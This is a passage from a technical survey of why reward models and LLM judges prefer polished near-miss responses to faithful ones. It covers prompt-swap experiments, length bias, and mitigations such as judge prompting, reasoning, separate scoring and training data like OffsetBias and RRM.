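All three scorers prefer the polished near miss to the plain faithful response, so they would fail the same pair in LLMBar's Neighbor set. Scorer A rewards faithfulness, but it rewards polish more. Scorer B prefers the near miss even when the styles match. Scorer C picks the faithful response when both are plain but the near miss when both are polished, as if good writing kept it from detecting the failure.

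Subtracting 1.0 from the score of every polished response would fix scorer A completely. Scorer B would still score the near miss higher in every pairing, because both faithful responses would get 1.5 and both near misses 2.0. Scorer C would get the mixed pair right but still fail when both responses are polished.

RM-Bench comes closest to this design, with two levels of correctness and three of style, but its wrong answers aren't near misses. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs correct long reasoning with incorrect short reasoning, and the reverse, for judges that also handle images. Like RM-Bench, it varies correctness rather than faithfulness to the instruction. LLMBar's Neighbor set uses weak and strong writers and mainly supplies the mixed pair.

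In Precise IF and IF-RewardBench, one model writes all the responses to a prompt, so their styles are matched. Skywork's reward model still ordered only about 57% of IF-RewardBench's pairs correctly, which means a preference for polish can't be the main cause of its errors when a response breaks a single requirement. The evidence is weaker for responses that answer a neighbouring question. But the smallest reward model scored below chance on Focus, where right and wrong responses come from the same pool of writers, and this suggests that polish isn't the whole cause there either.

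### When length carries information

Longer answers are sometimes better, and in those cases a scorer should prefer them. Soumik included 25 pairs in which the shorter response was a cut-off version of the longer one, and each of the five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question under the same judge and found that doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. That might be bias, or the longer answers might have covered more of what a doctor needs to know.

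In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons alone can't separate a judge's bias from response quality when each response has its own unknown quality. Suppose a judge treats an elaborate response as worth 3 points. The response's quality could be 3 with no bonus for elaboration, or 2 with a bonus of 1. Both accounts predict the same verdicts, however many comparisons the researcher collects. A statistical correction therefore has to assume an answer, usually that quality and elaboration are unrelated. AlpacaEval's regression avoids this exact problem by estimating one quality term per model instead of one per response, but it still assumes that a model's longer responses aren't better for reasons other than length.

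When the assumption fails, the correction removes real quality. Xu and colleagues found that the correction helped on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the attractive response is wrong by design, and hurt on two other datasets. Presenting the same content both tersely and elaborately, as in the two-by-two test, avoids this problem because any difference in reward must then come from the presentation.

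Their experiments also suggest that "length bias" is an imprecise name, because extra length helped only when the text looked substantial. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two equally correct answers every time, but it marked down obvious filler. Among the fifteen judges they tested, the preference for elaborate answers was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones.

Reducing an early reward model's reliance on length could also make it much less accurate. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths of the training pairs for general questions, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy on held-out preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Either length had been a real sign of quality in that data, or the reward model had learned little else. The loss isn't inevitable, since another change to the training halved the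 correlation without reducing accuracy.

A near miss can also be informative. The bird paragraph contains true facts about how robins and penguins guard their eggs, and a correction that removes empty padding would not remove them. A harsher length penalty would lower the paragraph's score, but it would equally lower the score of a paragraph of the same length on the platypus, the sea turtle and the salmon.

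## Experiments that remove or swap the prompt

Changing the prompt while keeping the response fixed tests more directly whether a scorer uses the instruction. If removing the words "that are not birds" from the prompt doesn't change the bird paragraph's score, the scorer wasn't using them. Researchers have deleted prompts, replaced them with unrelated ones and, less often, with similar ones. Their results seem at first to disagree.

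### Why training lets a reward model ignore the prompt

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dataset rarely contains the same two responses under a second prompt, because there are far more possible responses than a dataset can hold. A reward model can therefore lower the Bradley-Terry loss by learning which response in each pair is better, without learning what in the prompt made it better.

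Suppose the training data contains the prompt "Name three egg-laying birds", with "Robin, penguin, ostrich" chosen and "Platypus, sea turtle, salmon" rejected. A reward model scores the first response 3 points higher than the second, whatever the prompt. On this example, it assigns the right choice a probability of σ(3), or 95%, and its loss is only 0.05. If a user asks for egg-laying animals that are not birds, the gap is still 3, so the reward model assigns a probability of 95% to the wrong choice.

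The loss would penalise this only if the training data also contained the second prompt, with the labels reversed. For a reward that depends on the response alone and has a gap of $d$, the average loss over the two pairs is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

At $d = 3$ this comes to 1.55. The lowest value a reward model can reach without using the prompt is 0.69, at $d = 0$, where it gives the two responses even odds. Ordinary preference data has few such reversals, so training seldom pushes the model to use the prompt.

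This is only what the loss allows, and training may still produce a better reward model. A reward model starts out as a language model, which already relates a response to the text before it, and the prompt often helps predict which response people preferred. We therefore have to measure how much a trained reward model uses the prompt.

### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

Mao and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of two parts:

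$$r_\theta(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

The prompt-free reward, $r_2$, depends only on the response, and the prompt-related reward, $r_1$, is the rest of the total reward. Preferences depend only on the difference in reward between two responses, so the method splits that difference into two parts, $\Delta r_\theta = \Delta r_1 + \Delta r_2$.

The obvious way to estimate the prompt-free gap is to average the gap over many prompts, but one extreme value can dominate an average. Suppose a response leads by 9 points under one prompt and trails by 1 under each of three others. It leads by 1.5 on average, although the reward model prefers the other response under three prompts out of four. Mao and colleagues therefore average preferences instead of rewards. If $\Delta_x$ is the whole gap under prompt $x$, they define the prompt-free gap as the value of $\Delta r_2$ that satisfies

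$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(\Delta_x - \Delta r_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Subtracting this value leaves a gap that favours neither response on average over the prompts. In the example, the answer is −0.31, which correctly puts the other response slightly ahead. The left side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a program can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval, without a second model.

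With two equally likely prompts the arithmetic is simple:

| Gap under prompt 1 | Gap under prompt 2 | Prompt-free gap | Prompt-related gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 and 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | +1 and −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | +3 and −3 |

The reward model in the top row gives the same scores whatever the prompt is. In the middle row, changing the prompt changes the model's scores but never which response it prefers. In the bottom row, the model's preference depends entirely on the prompt.

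Mao and colleagues formally justify the equation above using mutual information, a measure of how much information one random quantity gives about another. They turn each part of the reward into a random preference label and set two conditions. The prompt-related label must give no information about the reward model's preference averaged over prompts, and the prompt-free label must give no more information about the model's actual preference than about the averaged one. Infinite reward gaps would satisfy both conditions trivially, because the labels would never vary. Mao and colleagues exclude that case and prove that, among the remaining solutions, the equation gives the one whose prompt-related label is least predictable.

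The weak point is the choice of prompts to average over. In principle, these should be prompts that could have led to both responses, weighted by how likely that is. If a language model with available weights wrote the responses, the method can compute this probability. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight $p$ and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. At $p = 1$, the whole gap counts as prompt-free, however much the reward depends on the prompt. Because the result depends partly on the choice of $p$, it is more useful for ranking training pairs than for measuring how far a reward model ignores its prompts. Mao and colleagues also concede that real rewards may not split into a sum, so they don't use $r_1$ as a score.

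### Random prompts and reweighted training

Their simplest experiment, which doesn't need the decomposition, tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on response pairs from two of its training datasets. They replaced each pair's prompt with random prompts from the same dataset and recomputed the reward gap between the two responses. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, as they would if the reward depended mostly on the response.

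If the random prompt asks for a soup recipe, neither a list of egg-laying animals nor a paragraph about birds answers it, so a scorer that still prefers the better-written one has made no clear mistake. The experiment shows that the gap came mainly from the responses, but not that it would remain under a prompt that called for the opposite choice.

One of Mao and colleagues' artificial datasets does include such prompts. They started with SHP, a set of preferences drawn from Reddit, and added reversed copies of some of its pairs. If people had preferred the longer response, the copy's prompt ended with a request for a response "as short as possible", and the label switched to the shorter response. If people had preferred the shorter one, the added sentence asked for the longest possible response, and the label switched to the longer one. Each copied pair appears under two nearly identical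 prompts with opposite labels, as in the example of the two bird questions.

A second artificial dataset tests a response-only shortcut. In 80% of its pairs the chosen response is longer, so a reward model can get most of them right by measuring length.

The proposed remedy changes the order in which the reward model learns from training pairs. Each training step computes the prompt-free gap of every sampled pair and updates the model only on pairs with a small or negative gap. In most of these pairs, the label goes against what the model would prefer without a prompt, as when people chose the shorter response. The other pairs return to the pool, but each can return only a limited number of times.

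On the length-biased data, standard training quickly raised the prompt-free gap for pairs where the longer response was right and lowered it for the others. Reweighting kept the gap near zero for both kinds of pair. On the reversed pairs, standard training produced a reward model whose prompt-free part gave higher scores to the responses people had originally rejected. Mao and colleagues say this is because the reversed labels follow from length alone. That isn't quite right, since the added sentence sometimes calls for the long response and sometimes for the short one, so the model probably learned something from the sentence. With reweighting, both the original and the reversed pairs had positive prompt-related gaps.

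The table gives scores on the original RewardBench after standard and reweighted training, in percent, where chance is 50%. RLHFlow is a large mixture of public preference data. Most pairs in Chat Hard come from LLMBar, and many of those contain near misses.

| Training data | Starting model | Average, standard | Average, reweighted | Chat Hard, standard | Chat Hard, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
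| SHP, longer response usually right | Llama 3.2 1B | 50.6 | 55.8 | 29.8 | 31.1 |
| SHP with reversed pairs | Llama 3.2 1B | 46.4 | 51.6 | 28.5 | 30.9 |
| SHP | Mistral 7B | 55 | 64 | 33 | 39 |
| SHP | Llama 3 8B | 63 | 72 | 39 | 46 |
| RLHFlow | Mistral 7B | 66 | 75 | 49 | 56 |
| RLHFlow | Llama 3 8B | 72 | 82 | 50 | 59 |

Reweighting raised the average by 5 to 10 points every time. It also beat RRM, which adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data and reached 77% in the setting of the last row. When the SHP-trained reward model chose the best of 32 responses, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 35.8% to 44.7%.

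Reweighting also helped on Chat Hard, but four of the six reweighted models still scored below chance, and the best got 59%. Many of these pairs set a plain correct answer against a polished wrong one, so even a weaker preference for polish would still produce errors. Reweighting may improve a reward model's general accuracy, but it doesn't teach the model to reject near misses reliably.

### Deleting the question from a maths problem

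A scorer that ignores the prompt should score responses equally well without it. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing the question from the input to reward models for mathematics. These models estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They learn from solutions labelled right or wrong rather than from preference pairs, so the argument about shared prompts doesn't apply directly. A scorer could still learn to recognise sound-looking solutions without reading the question.

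Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each problem in four test sets and measured how much a solution's score changed when they deleted part of the input. Deleting the question generally changed the score least, deleting the second half of the steps usually changed it more, and deleting everything except the final answer changed it most. The ranking of the solutions was also most stable when only the question was deleted.

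They then used the scores to choose among solutions. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four test sets when a reward model chose the best of eight solutions from a small Llama model. The outcome scorer was trained on whether whole solutions were correct, and the step scorer on whether individual steps were correct.

| Input to the scorer | Outcome scorer | Step scorer |
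|---|---|---|
| No selection | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution only | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question and first half of solution | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Another problem's question and solution | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the scorers still produced about three quarters of the improvement. With a stronger solver, a different reward model and 16 solutions to choose from, deleting the question lowered the result only slightly, from 67.4% to 67.2%, though selection had added just three points.

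Xu and colleagues' own results limit their conclusion that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the problem. A maths solution tends to restate the problem as it goes ("She starts with 12 apples and gives away 5"), so a scorer can often reconstruct a deleted question. The last row of the table gives stronger evidence that the question matters, since supplying the wrong one eliminated the whole improvement. A scorer that ignored the question would have done just as well with the wrong one. For the outcome scorer, removing the question even lowered performance slightly more than removing half the solution.

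In the experiment most relevant to near misses, Xu and colleagues kept the problem's wording but replaced its numbers with random values, producing a similar instruction for which a previously correct solution is wrong. This changed scores more than deleting the question or swapping in a different one, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The scorers were evidently sensitive to the mismatch. Xu and colleagues reported only the size of the changes, not the direction, but scores probably fell for solutions that had been correct. Mismatched numbers are also easy to detect, since a solution normally repeats the numbers in the question. A scorer that detects them could still overlook the word "not" in an instruction.

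### One response under many prompts

The strongest evidence that reward models do use the prompt comes from *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how well reward models select training data from a pool that spans many prompts. To understand the reward models' scores, the study took 519 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset with two human-rated responses per prompt, and scored each response under its own prompt and under many others.

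In an ordinary dataset every response appears under a single prompt, so a high score could mean a good response or just a prompt that tends to produce high scores. A crossed design, in which the same responses appear under several prompts, can tell these apart. The fit has roughly this form:

$$s(x,y) = \mu + a_y + b_x + m\,\mathbb{1}[x = x_y] + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_y$ is the effect of the response, $b_x$ is the effect of the prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The term $m$ is added only when $x$ is the response's own prompt, $x_y$. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report that $m$ was the largest term, 4 to 18 times the response effect. They give this figure only in one sentence of an appendix, but their separate tables support it. In six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, swapping in a random prompt lowered a response's score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard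 deviations. Responses scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four random ones in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The prompt itself could cause part of such a drop, because adding a constant to every reward under one prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. As a control, the researchers replaced each response with the same polite sentence thanking the user for the question. The original prompt then gave a higher reward than the random ones no more often than chance, so its earlier higher rewards must have come from its match with the actual response.

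They also trained small reward models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 6,667 preference pairs using the standard loss. These models ranked the original prompt above four random ones for 91% and 95% of responses. This training permits a reward model to ignore the prompt, but these models did not. Models trained on people's numerical ratings of the same responses were more sensitive to the prompt. At the larger size, their scores dropped by 2.8 standard deviations, compared with 2.0 for the standard loss.

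A small formatting mistake could make a reward model seem almost insensitive to the prompt. For most of these reward models, the score is read from a marker at the end of the response. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out the marker, the drop under random prompts shrank from 3.2 standard deviations to 0.5 for one Skywork model and from 3.3 to 0.3 for URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B.

### Whether the findings conflict

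Mao and colleagues found that reward gaps between responses barely changed under random prompts, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that scores dropped sharply. Both can be true of the same reward model. Suppose a reward model gives 4 points to any response on the right topic, plus up to 3 for good writing. With the original prompt, a well-written response scores 7 and a poorly written one scores 4. With a random prompt, they score 3 and 0, so both scores fall by 4 points but the gap stays at 3.

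Such a scorer would reject a soup recipe given in response to a question about animals. It would still fail on near misses, because the bird paragraph and the list of non-birds would both get the 4 points for topic, and the better-written one would score higher.

But other figures on score gaps in *Poolwise* suggest that QRM-Llama3-8B isn't typical. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how much the score gap between two responses to the same prompt grows with the gap in their human ratings. If score gaps didn't depend on the prompt, this slope would stay the same under a random prompt. For one Skywork model, it fell from 0.46 to 0.06 standard deviations of score per standard deviation of rating. For ArmoRM, which was trained on ratings, it fell from 0.36 to 0.10. On an older set of rated responses, three of the six slopes turned negative under a random prompt, so the more helpful response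 tended to score lower. That makes sense if helpful responses are more specific to the original question.

The exception was the reward model from the Tulu 3 project, whose slope fell only from 0.30 to 0.23. It behaves much as Mao and colleagues describe. The comparison isn't exact, since a gap could lose its relation to helpfulness but stay large for some other reason, such as style. QRM-Llama3-8B's gaps may also have been unusually stable because the test used its own training pairs. Still, only some reward models seem to be insensitive to the prompt.

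### Prompts close to the original

A random prompt is nearly always about something else, so a change in score when one is swapped in shows only that the scorer is sensitive to topic. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried the most similar other prompt in the dataset, but this made little difference to the drop, probably because even the nearest of about 500 prompts is still very different. They therefore had a language model write new prompts: related tasks that ask for something else, broader questions that include the original, narrower sub-questions, and paraphrases.

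The table shows the average drop in score, in standard deviations. For paraphrases, it shows the average size of the change, whether up or down. The last column shows accuracy on Focus, the RewardBench 2 set in which the wrong responses answer altered versions of the prompt.

| Reward model | Random prompt | Related task | Broader question | Paraphrase | Focus, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 3.60 | 2.55 | 1.19 | 0.23 | 94 |
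| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 96 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 2.16 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 97 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 1.90 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 73 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 1.77 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 51 |

The drop in score shrinks as the new prompt gets closer to the original, but it remains several times larger than the effect of a paraphrase. These reward models can therefore distinguish a change in what the user wants from a change in wording. When the new prompt was a broader question, the response left part of it unanswered, much like a near miss, and scored higher under its original prompt in about 90% to 95% of cases. When the new prompt was a narrower sub-question, the response scored higher under the original in only 69% to 79% of cases. The remaining cases are harder to call errors, because a full answer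 to the original question usually answers the sub-question too.

The drop under random prompts is a poor predictor of performance on near misses. ArmoRM had the largest drop but scored only 73% on Focus. The drop under prompts for related tasks predicts Focus scores better, as the three reward models with the largest drops are the three that scored above 90%. Six models are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern would be expected if recognising the topic and recognising the task are separate abilities. Neither ability is the same as checking a detail, and all six models scored below 50% on Precise IF, where the wrong responses break a single constraint.

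A scorer can always give a response a higher score under the prompt it was written for than under another prompt, and still rank the wrong response higher. The invented rewards below are for the terse list and the bird paragraph under two similar prompts.

| Response | "Name three egg-laying animals that are not birds" | "Describe three egg-laying birds" |
|---|---|---|
| List of non-birds | 1 | 0 |
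| Paragraph on birds | 2 | 3 |

Each response scores one point higher under the prompt it answers, so this scorer would pass every test that keeps the response fixed and changes the prompt. Under the first prompt, however, it scores the paragraph above the correct response, 2 to 1. In Mao and colleagues' terms, the paragraph has a prompt-free lead of 2 points, and the prompt shifts that lead by only 1 in either direction. The scorer chooses correctly only if matching the prompt adds more to the score than the wrong response's other qualities do.

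A complete test would score both responses under both prompts and check whether the preference reverses. LLMBar's case study on unhelpful answers comes close to this with judges from 2023. GPT-4 reversed its choice almost every time, while LLaMA-2-70B hardly ever did.

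## Methods that make scorers attend to the instruction

Attempts to fix scorers also help show why they fail. If a new prompt corrects a judge's verdict, the model could already recognise the failure but either did not check for it or gave it too little weight. If only new training data corrects the verdict, the scorer could probably fit the old data without using the instruction. If a method fixes one kind of near miss but not another, that suggests the two have different causes.

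### Telling the judge what to look for

Zeng and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4 on the LLMBar pairs. The simplest addition is a list of general rules, the first of which tells the judge to put honest execution of the instruction above everything else. A second method has the judge write its own criteria for the instruction before comparing the responses. For the egg question, the criteria might be that the response names three animals, that all of them lay eggs and that none is a bird. A third method has the judge answer the instruction itself and use its answer as a reference.

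The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent on three of the adversarial sets, where chance is 50%.

| Prompt | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Rules | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 |
| Rules and short written reasoning | 75.0 | 83.2 | 74.5 |
| Rules and own reference answer | 80.6 | 87.5 | 77.7 |
| Rules and own criteria | 83.2 | 89.7 | 73.4 |
| Rules, own criteria and own reference answer | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 |

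The full prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21 points on Neighbor and 13 on GPTInst, where the wrong response answers a different instruction. It did not help on GPTOut, where the wrong response is a poor attempt at the right instruction. Accuracy there fell by four points, but that was only four verdicts out of 94, so it could be chance. So the prompt made GPT-4 check which instruction each response answers, which it could evidently already do, but did not make it a better judge in general.

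Most of the gain came from the rules alone, which are easy to add. With only 134 pairs, the differences among the last three rows are too small to rank those methods. But *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that self-written criteria also helped a weaker judge, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on Neighbor from 34.3% to 56.0% with the rules already in the prompt.

Zeng and colleagues also tested a prompt that has GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders and, if the verdicts disagree, read both explanations and decide again. This made its verdicts on Neighbor more consistent between orders (97%, up from 93%) but no more accurate, so position bias explains little of GPT-4's errors on Neighbor.

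### Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

Writing out its reasoning first lowered GPT-4's accuracy on all three sets in the table, even though this is the best-known way to improve a language model's answers. Zeng and colleagues found that the reasoning often favoured the better-presented response even more strongly than a verdict given without reasoning did. Jeong and colleagues saw the same thing in later models. Reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on Neighbor from 34.3% to 22.4%. On the whole Adversarial set, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by five points and GPT-4o's by almost three.

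In one of their examples, the instruction is to give an example that illustrates the concept of artificial intelligence. The right response describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and plans its route, and the wrong one lists a dozen or so applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection. GPT-3.5 chose the list, and its stated reason was that the list was broader and more comprehensive. That description is accurate, but the user asked for one example.

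Models trained to reason at length give a different result. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models with a "thinking" mode that users can turn on or off. The next table gives their accuracy in percent on Chat Hard, which is mostly LLMBar pairs.

| Judge's setup | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 44.5 | 46.6 | 60.1 |
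| Rubric | 44.7 | 49.7 | 68.9 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.8 | 49.6 | 70.3 |
| Seven worked examples | 48.4 | 52.1 | 69.4 |
| Thinking | 46.6 | 60.1 | 78.8 |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking raised accuracy by almost 19 points, about twice as much as a rubric, a reference answer or worked examples did. On these pairs, it took 1.9 times as much computation as the plain prompt, while seven worked examples took 7.2 times as much. Thinking also made the model less sensitive to padding. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model lengthen the wrong responses in Chat Hard, the judge kept its original verdict 72% of the time with thinking and 59% without it.

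The smallest model barely improved with any setup and stayed below 50%, apparently because, unlike GPT-4, it couldn't recognise the failure however the researchers prompted it.

The results from 2023 and 2025 don't really conflict. Zeng and colleagues asked models not specially trained to reason for a few sentences, which is enough to justify a first impression but not to check it. Qwen 3's longer reasoning may let it reread the instruction and revise its judgment. Neither study varied only the length of the reasoning, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Wen and colleagues also found that reasoning helps when responses differ in one constraint, which makes sense because counting words or letters takes several steps.

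### Judging each response separately

Comparing two responses side by side may itself cause errors, because it draws attention to the most visible difference, which in a near-miss pair is often polish. Jeong and colleagues compare this to a job interview, where an interviewer who sees two candidates together may pick the more fluent speaker over the one with stronger technical skills.

They tested this by having the same models judge responses from LLMBar's Adversarial set and MT-Bench, in pairs and one at a time. They also tested a hybrid called PRePair, in which the judge writes an assessment of each response without seeing the other, then reads both assessments and picks a winner. Accuracy is in percent.

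| Judge | Adversarial, pairs | Adversarial, single | Adversarial, PRePair | MT-Bench, pairs | MT-Bench, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 60.7 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 67.2 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 80.9 | 67.9 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 87.8 | 86.2 | 69.4 | 52.3 |

Every judge did better on the adversarial pairs when it saw one response at a time, though GPT-4o gained only two points. This seems to contradict Zeng and colleagues, who found almost no difference for GPT-4. The scoring probably explains part of the discrepancy. Their judge gave whole-number grades, so about a third of the pairs tied. Jeong and colleagues weighted each possible grade by the probability the model gave it. If a judge puts 60% on a grade of 4 and 40% on a grade of 5, the response gets 4.4, so exact ties almost disappear.

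Pairwise judging worked better on MT-Bench, which reflects general human preferences. Jeong and colleagues used whole-number grades there, which produced ties that exaggerate the gap. But pairwise judging also did better on RewardBench's ordinary Chat set, where they used the weighted scores, with 88.0% against 75.7% for GPT-3.5 and 93.9% against 90.2% for GPT-4o. Seeing both responses helps when both do what the user asked and the judge has to weigh finer differences.

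Two of the researchers read 100 explanations that GPT-3.5 gave for wrong verdicts when asked for each response's strengths and weaknesses. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described a weakness of the response it then chose. Some of the researchers' assessments are debatable, but the result is consistent with the effect of the rules on GPT-4. In many wrong verdicts, the judge identifies the failure but gives it too little weight.

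A control experiment supports the idea that the side-by-side view matters. When GPT-3.5 could see both responses while writing the same separate assessments, it scored 37.6%, barely better than ordinary pairwise judging and far below PRePair's 54.2%. For GPT-4o, the two versions scored the same, so the side-by-side view seems not to distract a strong enough judge. PRePair needs three calls to the model instead of one, although a developer who compares many responses can reuse the assessments.

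### Training on answers to neighbouring instructions

Reward models take no judging instructions, so prompts can't help them, and repairing them usually means changing the training data. Park and colleagues trained on OffsetBias, their dataset of 8,504 preference pairs. In 3,062 of these pairs, the rejected response answers a similar but different instruction.

The method for making those pairs comes from LLMBar's GPTInst set. GPT-4 rewrites an instruction, and the researchers use a second prompt to check that the two versions require different responses. GPT-4 then answers the rewrite, which gives the rejected response. The chosen response answers the original instruction and comes from GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset, so it is usually less well written than the rejected one. In the other 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a response with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact or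 a missing part. The researchers discarded every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary preferences got right.

They trained their Llama 3 8B judge both with and without OffsetBias added to the existing preference data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 47.8 | 72.2 |
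| Existing preferences | 64.2 | 73.4 | 59.6 | 57.6 | 73.7 |
| Existing preferences and OffsetBias | 81.0 | 91.8 | 60.6 | 71.7 | 77.9 |

Ordinary preference data had already doubled the judge's accuracy on Neighbor, and OffsetBias, which is about 3% of the size, added another 17 points. When the researchers left out the pairs with neighbouring instructions, accuracy on LLMBar as a whole fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, but it fell by less than half a point on MT-Bench and on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Leaving out the pairs with deliberate flaws instead lowered all three scores by three to five points.

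The judge may have learned patterns from how the test set was built instead of learning to follow instructions. Its highest final score is on GPTInst, the set that OffsetBias imitates, and Park and colleagues attribute the drop in the ablation to the similar construction. The judge could have learned a crude rule such as "the better-written response is wrong", or "reject whatever sounds like GPT-4", since GPT-4 wrote nearly 90% of the rejected responses.

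Two results count against the idea that the judge simply learned to reject GPT-4's style. GPT-4 also wrote the wrong responses in GPTOut, so such a judge should have improved there, but accuracy rose by only one point. Accuracy also rose on MT-Bench, where GPT-4's responses tend to be the better ones. The gains on Neighbor are somewhat reassuring too, because its pairs use instructions found by search and responses from different writers. But Neighbor still pairs a weaker writer's right answer with a stronger writer's wrong one, as OffsetBias does. A cleaner test would use pairs with matched writers, like those in Focus.

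Park and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate experiment with a reward model. They trained a copy of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM on OffsetBias and some of the model's original data, then averaged the copy's weights with the original's. Accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 65.1% to 80.7%. On EvalBiasBench, their set of hand-made judge errors, the merged model got 10 of the 12 nested-instruction pairs right, up from 7, but only 7 of the 12 familiar-knowledge pairs, down from 11. Neither change is certain with so few pairs, but the results suggest that training a scorer to reject answers to rewritten questions doesn't automatically stop it from preferring the familiar answer to an altered question.

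### Mixing responses across prompts

A reward model trained on ordinary preference pairs can learn to score responses without using the prompt. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) address this by reusing responses written for other prompts, which requires no new writing or labelling.

For every training prompt, the method draws two other examples at random. This gives six responses: the prompt's own chosen and rejected ones, and four that answer something else. The six form 15 pairs, one of which is the original. The labels for the other 14 follow two rules:

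- In the eight pairs with one response of the prompt's own and one borrowed response, the prompt's own response wins, even if people had rejected it in the original pair.
- In the six pairs with two borrowed responses, the label is a tie.

The ties are meant to penalize rewards that ignore the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a soup recipe, and the two borrowed responses are the paragraph on birds and the list of non-birds. A model that prefers the paragraph whatever the prompt incurs a higher loss on this pair, because the correct prediction gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

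Most of the added pairs are too easy for a reward model to learn much from. Liu and colleagues therefore took a random half of them and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million new pairs to add to the 700,000 original ones. Training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the larger set raised its accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard questions from 51.5% to 65.6% but lowered its score on the reasoning questions from 94.6% to 90.6%. The new reward model also favored long responses less. Policies trained with it wrote responses averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for policies trained with the ordinary one, and scored much higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

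The improvement on Chat Hard is larger than any from reweighting by prompt-free reward, but the scorer still gets a third of the pairs wrong. This is probably because the borrowed responses are random, so a scorer can reject them by topic alone. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the added pairs removes the influence of features such as length, but this isn't enough for near misses. Suppose a scorer gives an on-topic response 4 points plus up to 3 for good writing, and gives an off-topic response 0. It gets all 14 added pairs right because every borrowed response is off topic. On the egg question, though, it gives the bird paragraph 7 points and the terse, correct list 4.

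Borrowing responses from similar prompts would close this loophole. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier method, Contrast Instructions, that swaps in similar instructions and responses. But the LLMBar paper found that the closest instruction in a dataset is often a paraphrase, so someone has to check that the borrowed response is wrong for the original instruction.

### Guessing the instruction from the response

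In a third family of methods, the scorer infers the instruction from the response alone and compares it with the real one, rather than directly judging whether the response fits. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) call their version FLIP in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*. They reason that small language models are much better at writing text than at judging it, and that inferring an instruction is a writing task.

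The model reads the response $y$ and writes the single instruction $x'$ that would most plausibly have produced it. The reward is the word overlap between $x'$ and the real instruction $x$, measured with the F1 score, which for words comes to

$$r(x,y) = F_1(x,x') = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in } x + \text{words in } x'}$$

The count ignores capital letters, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

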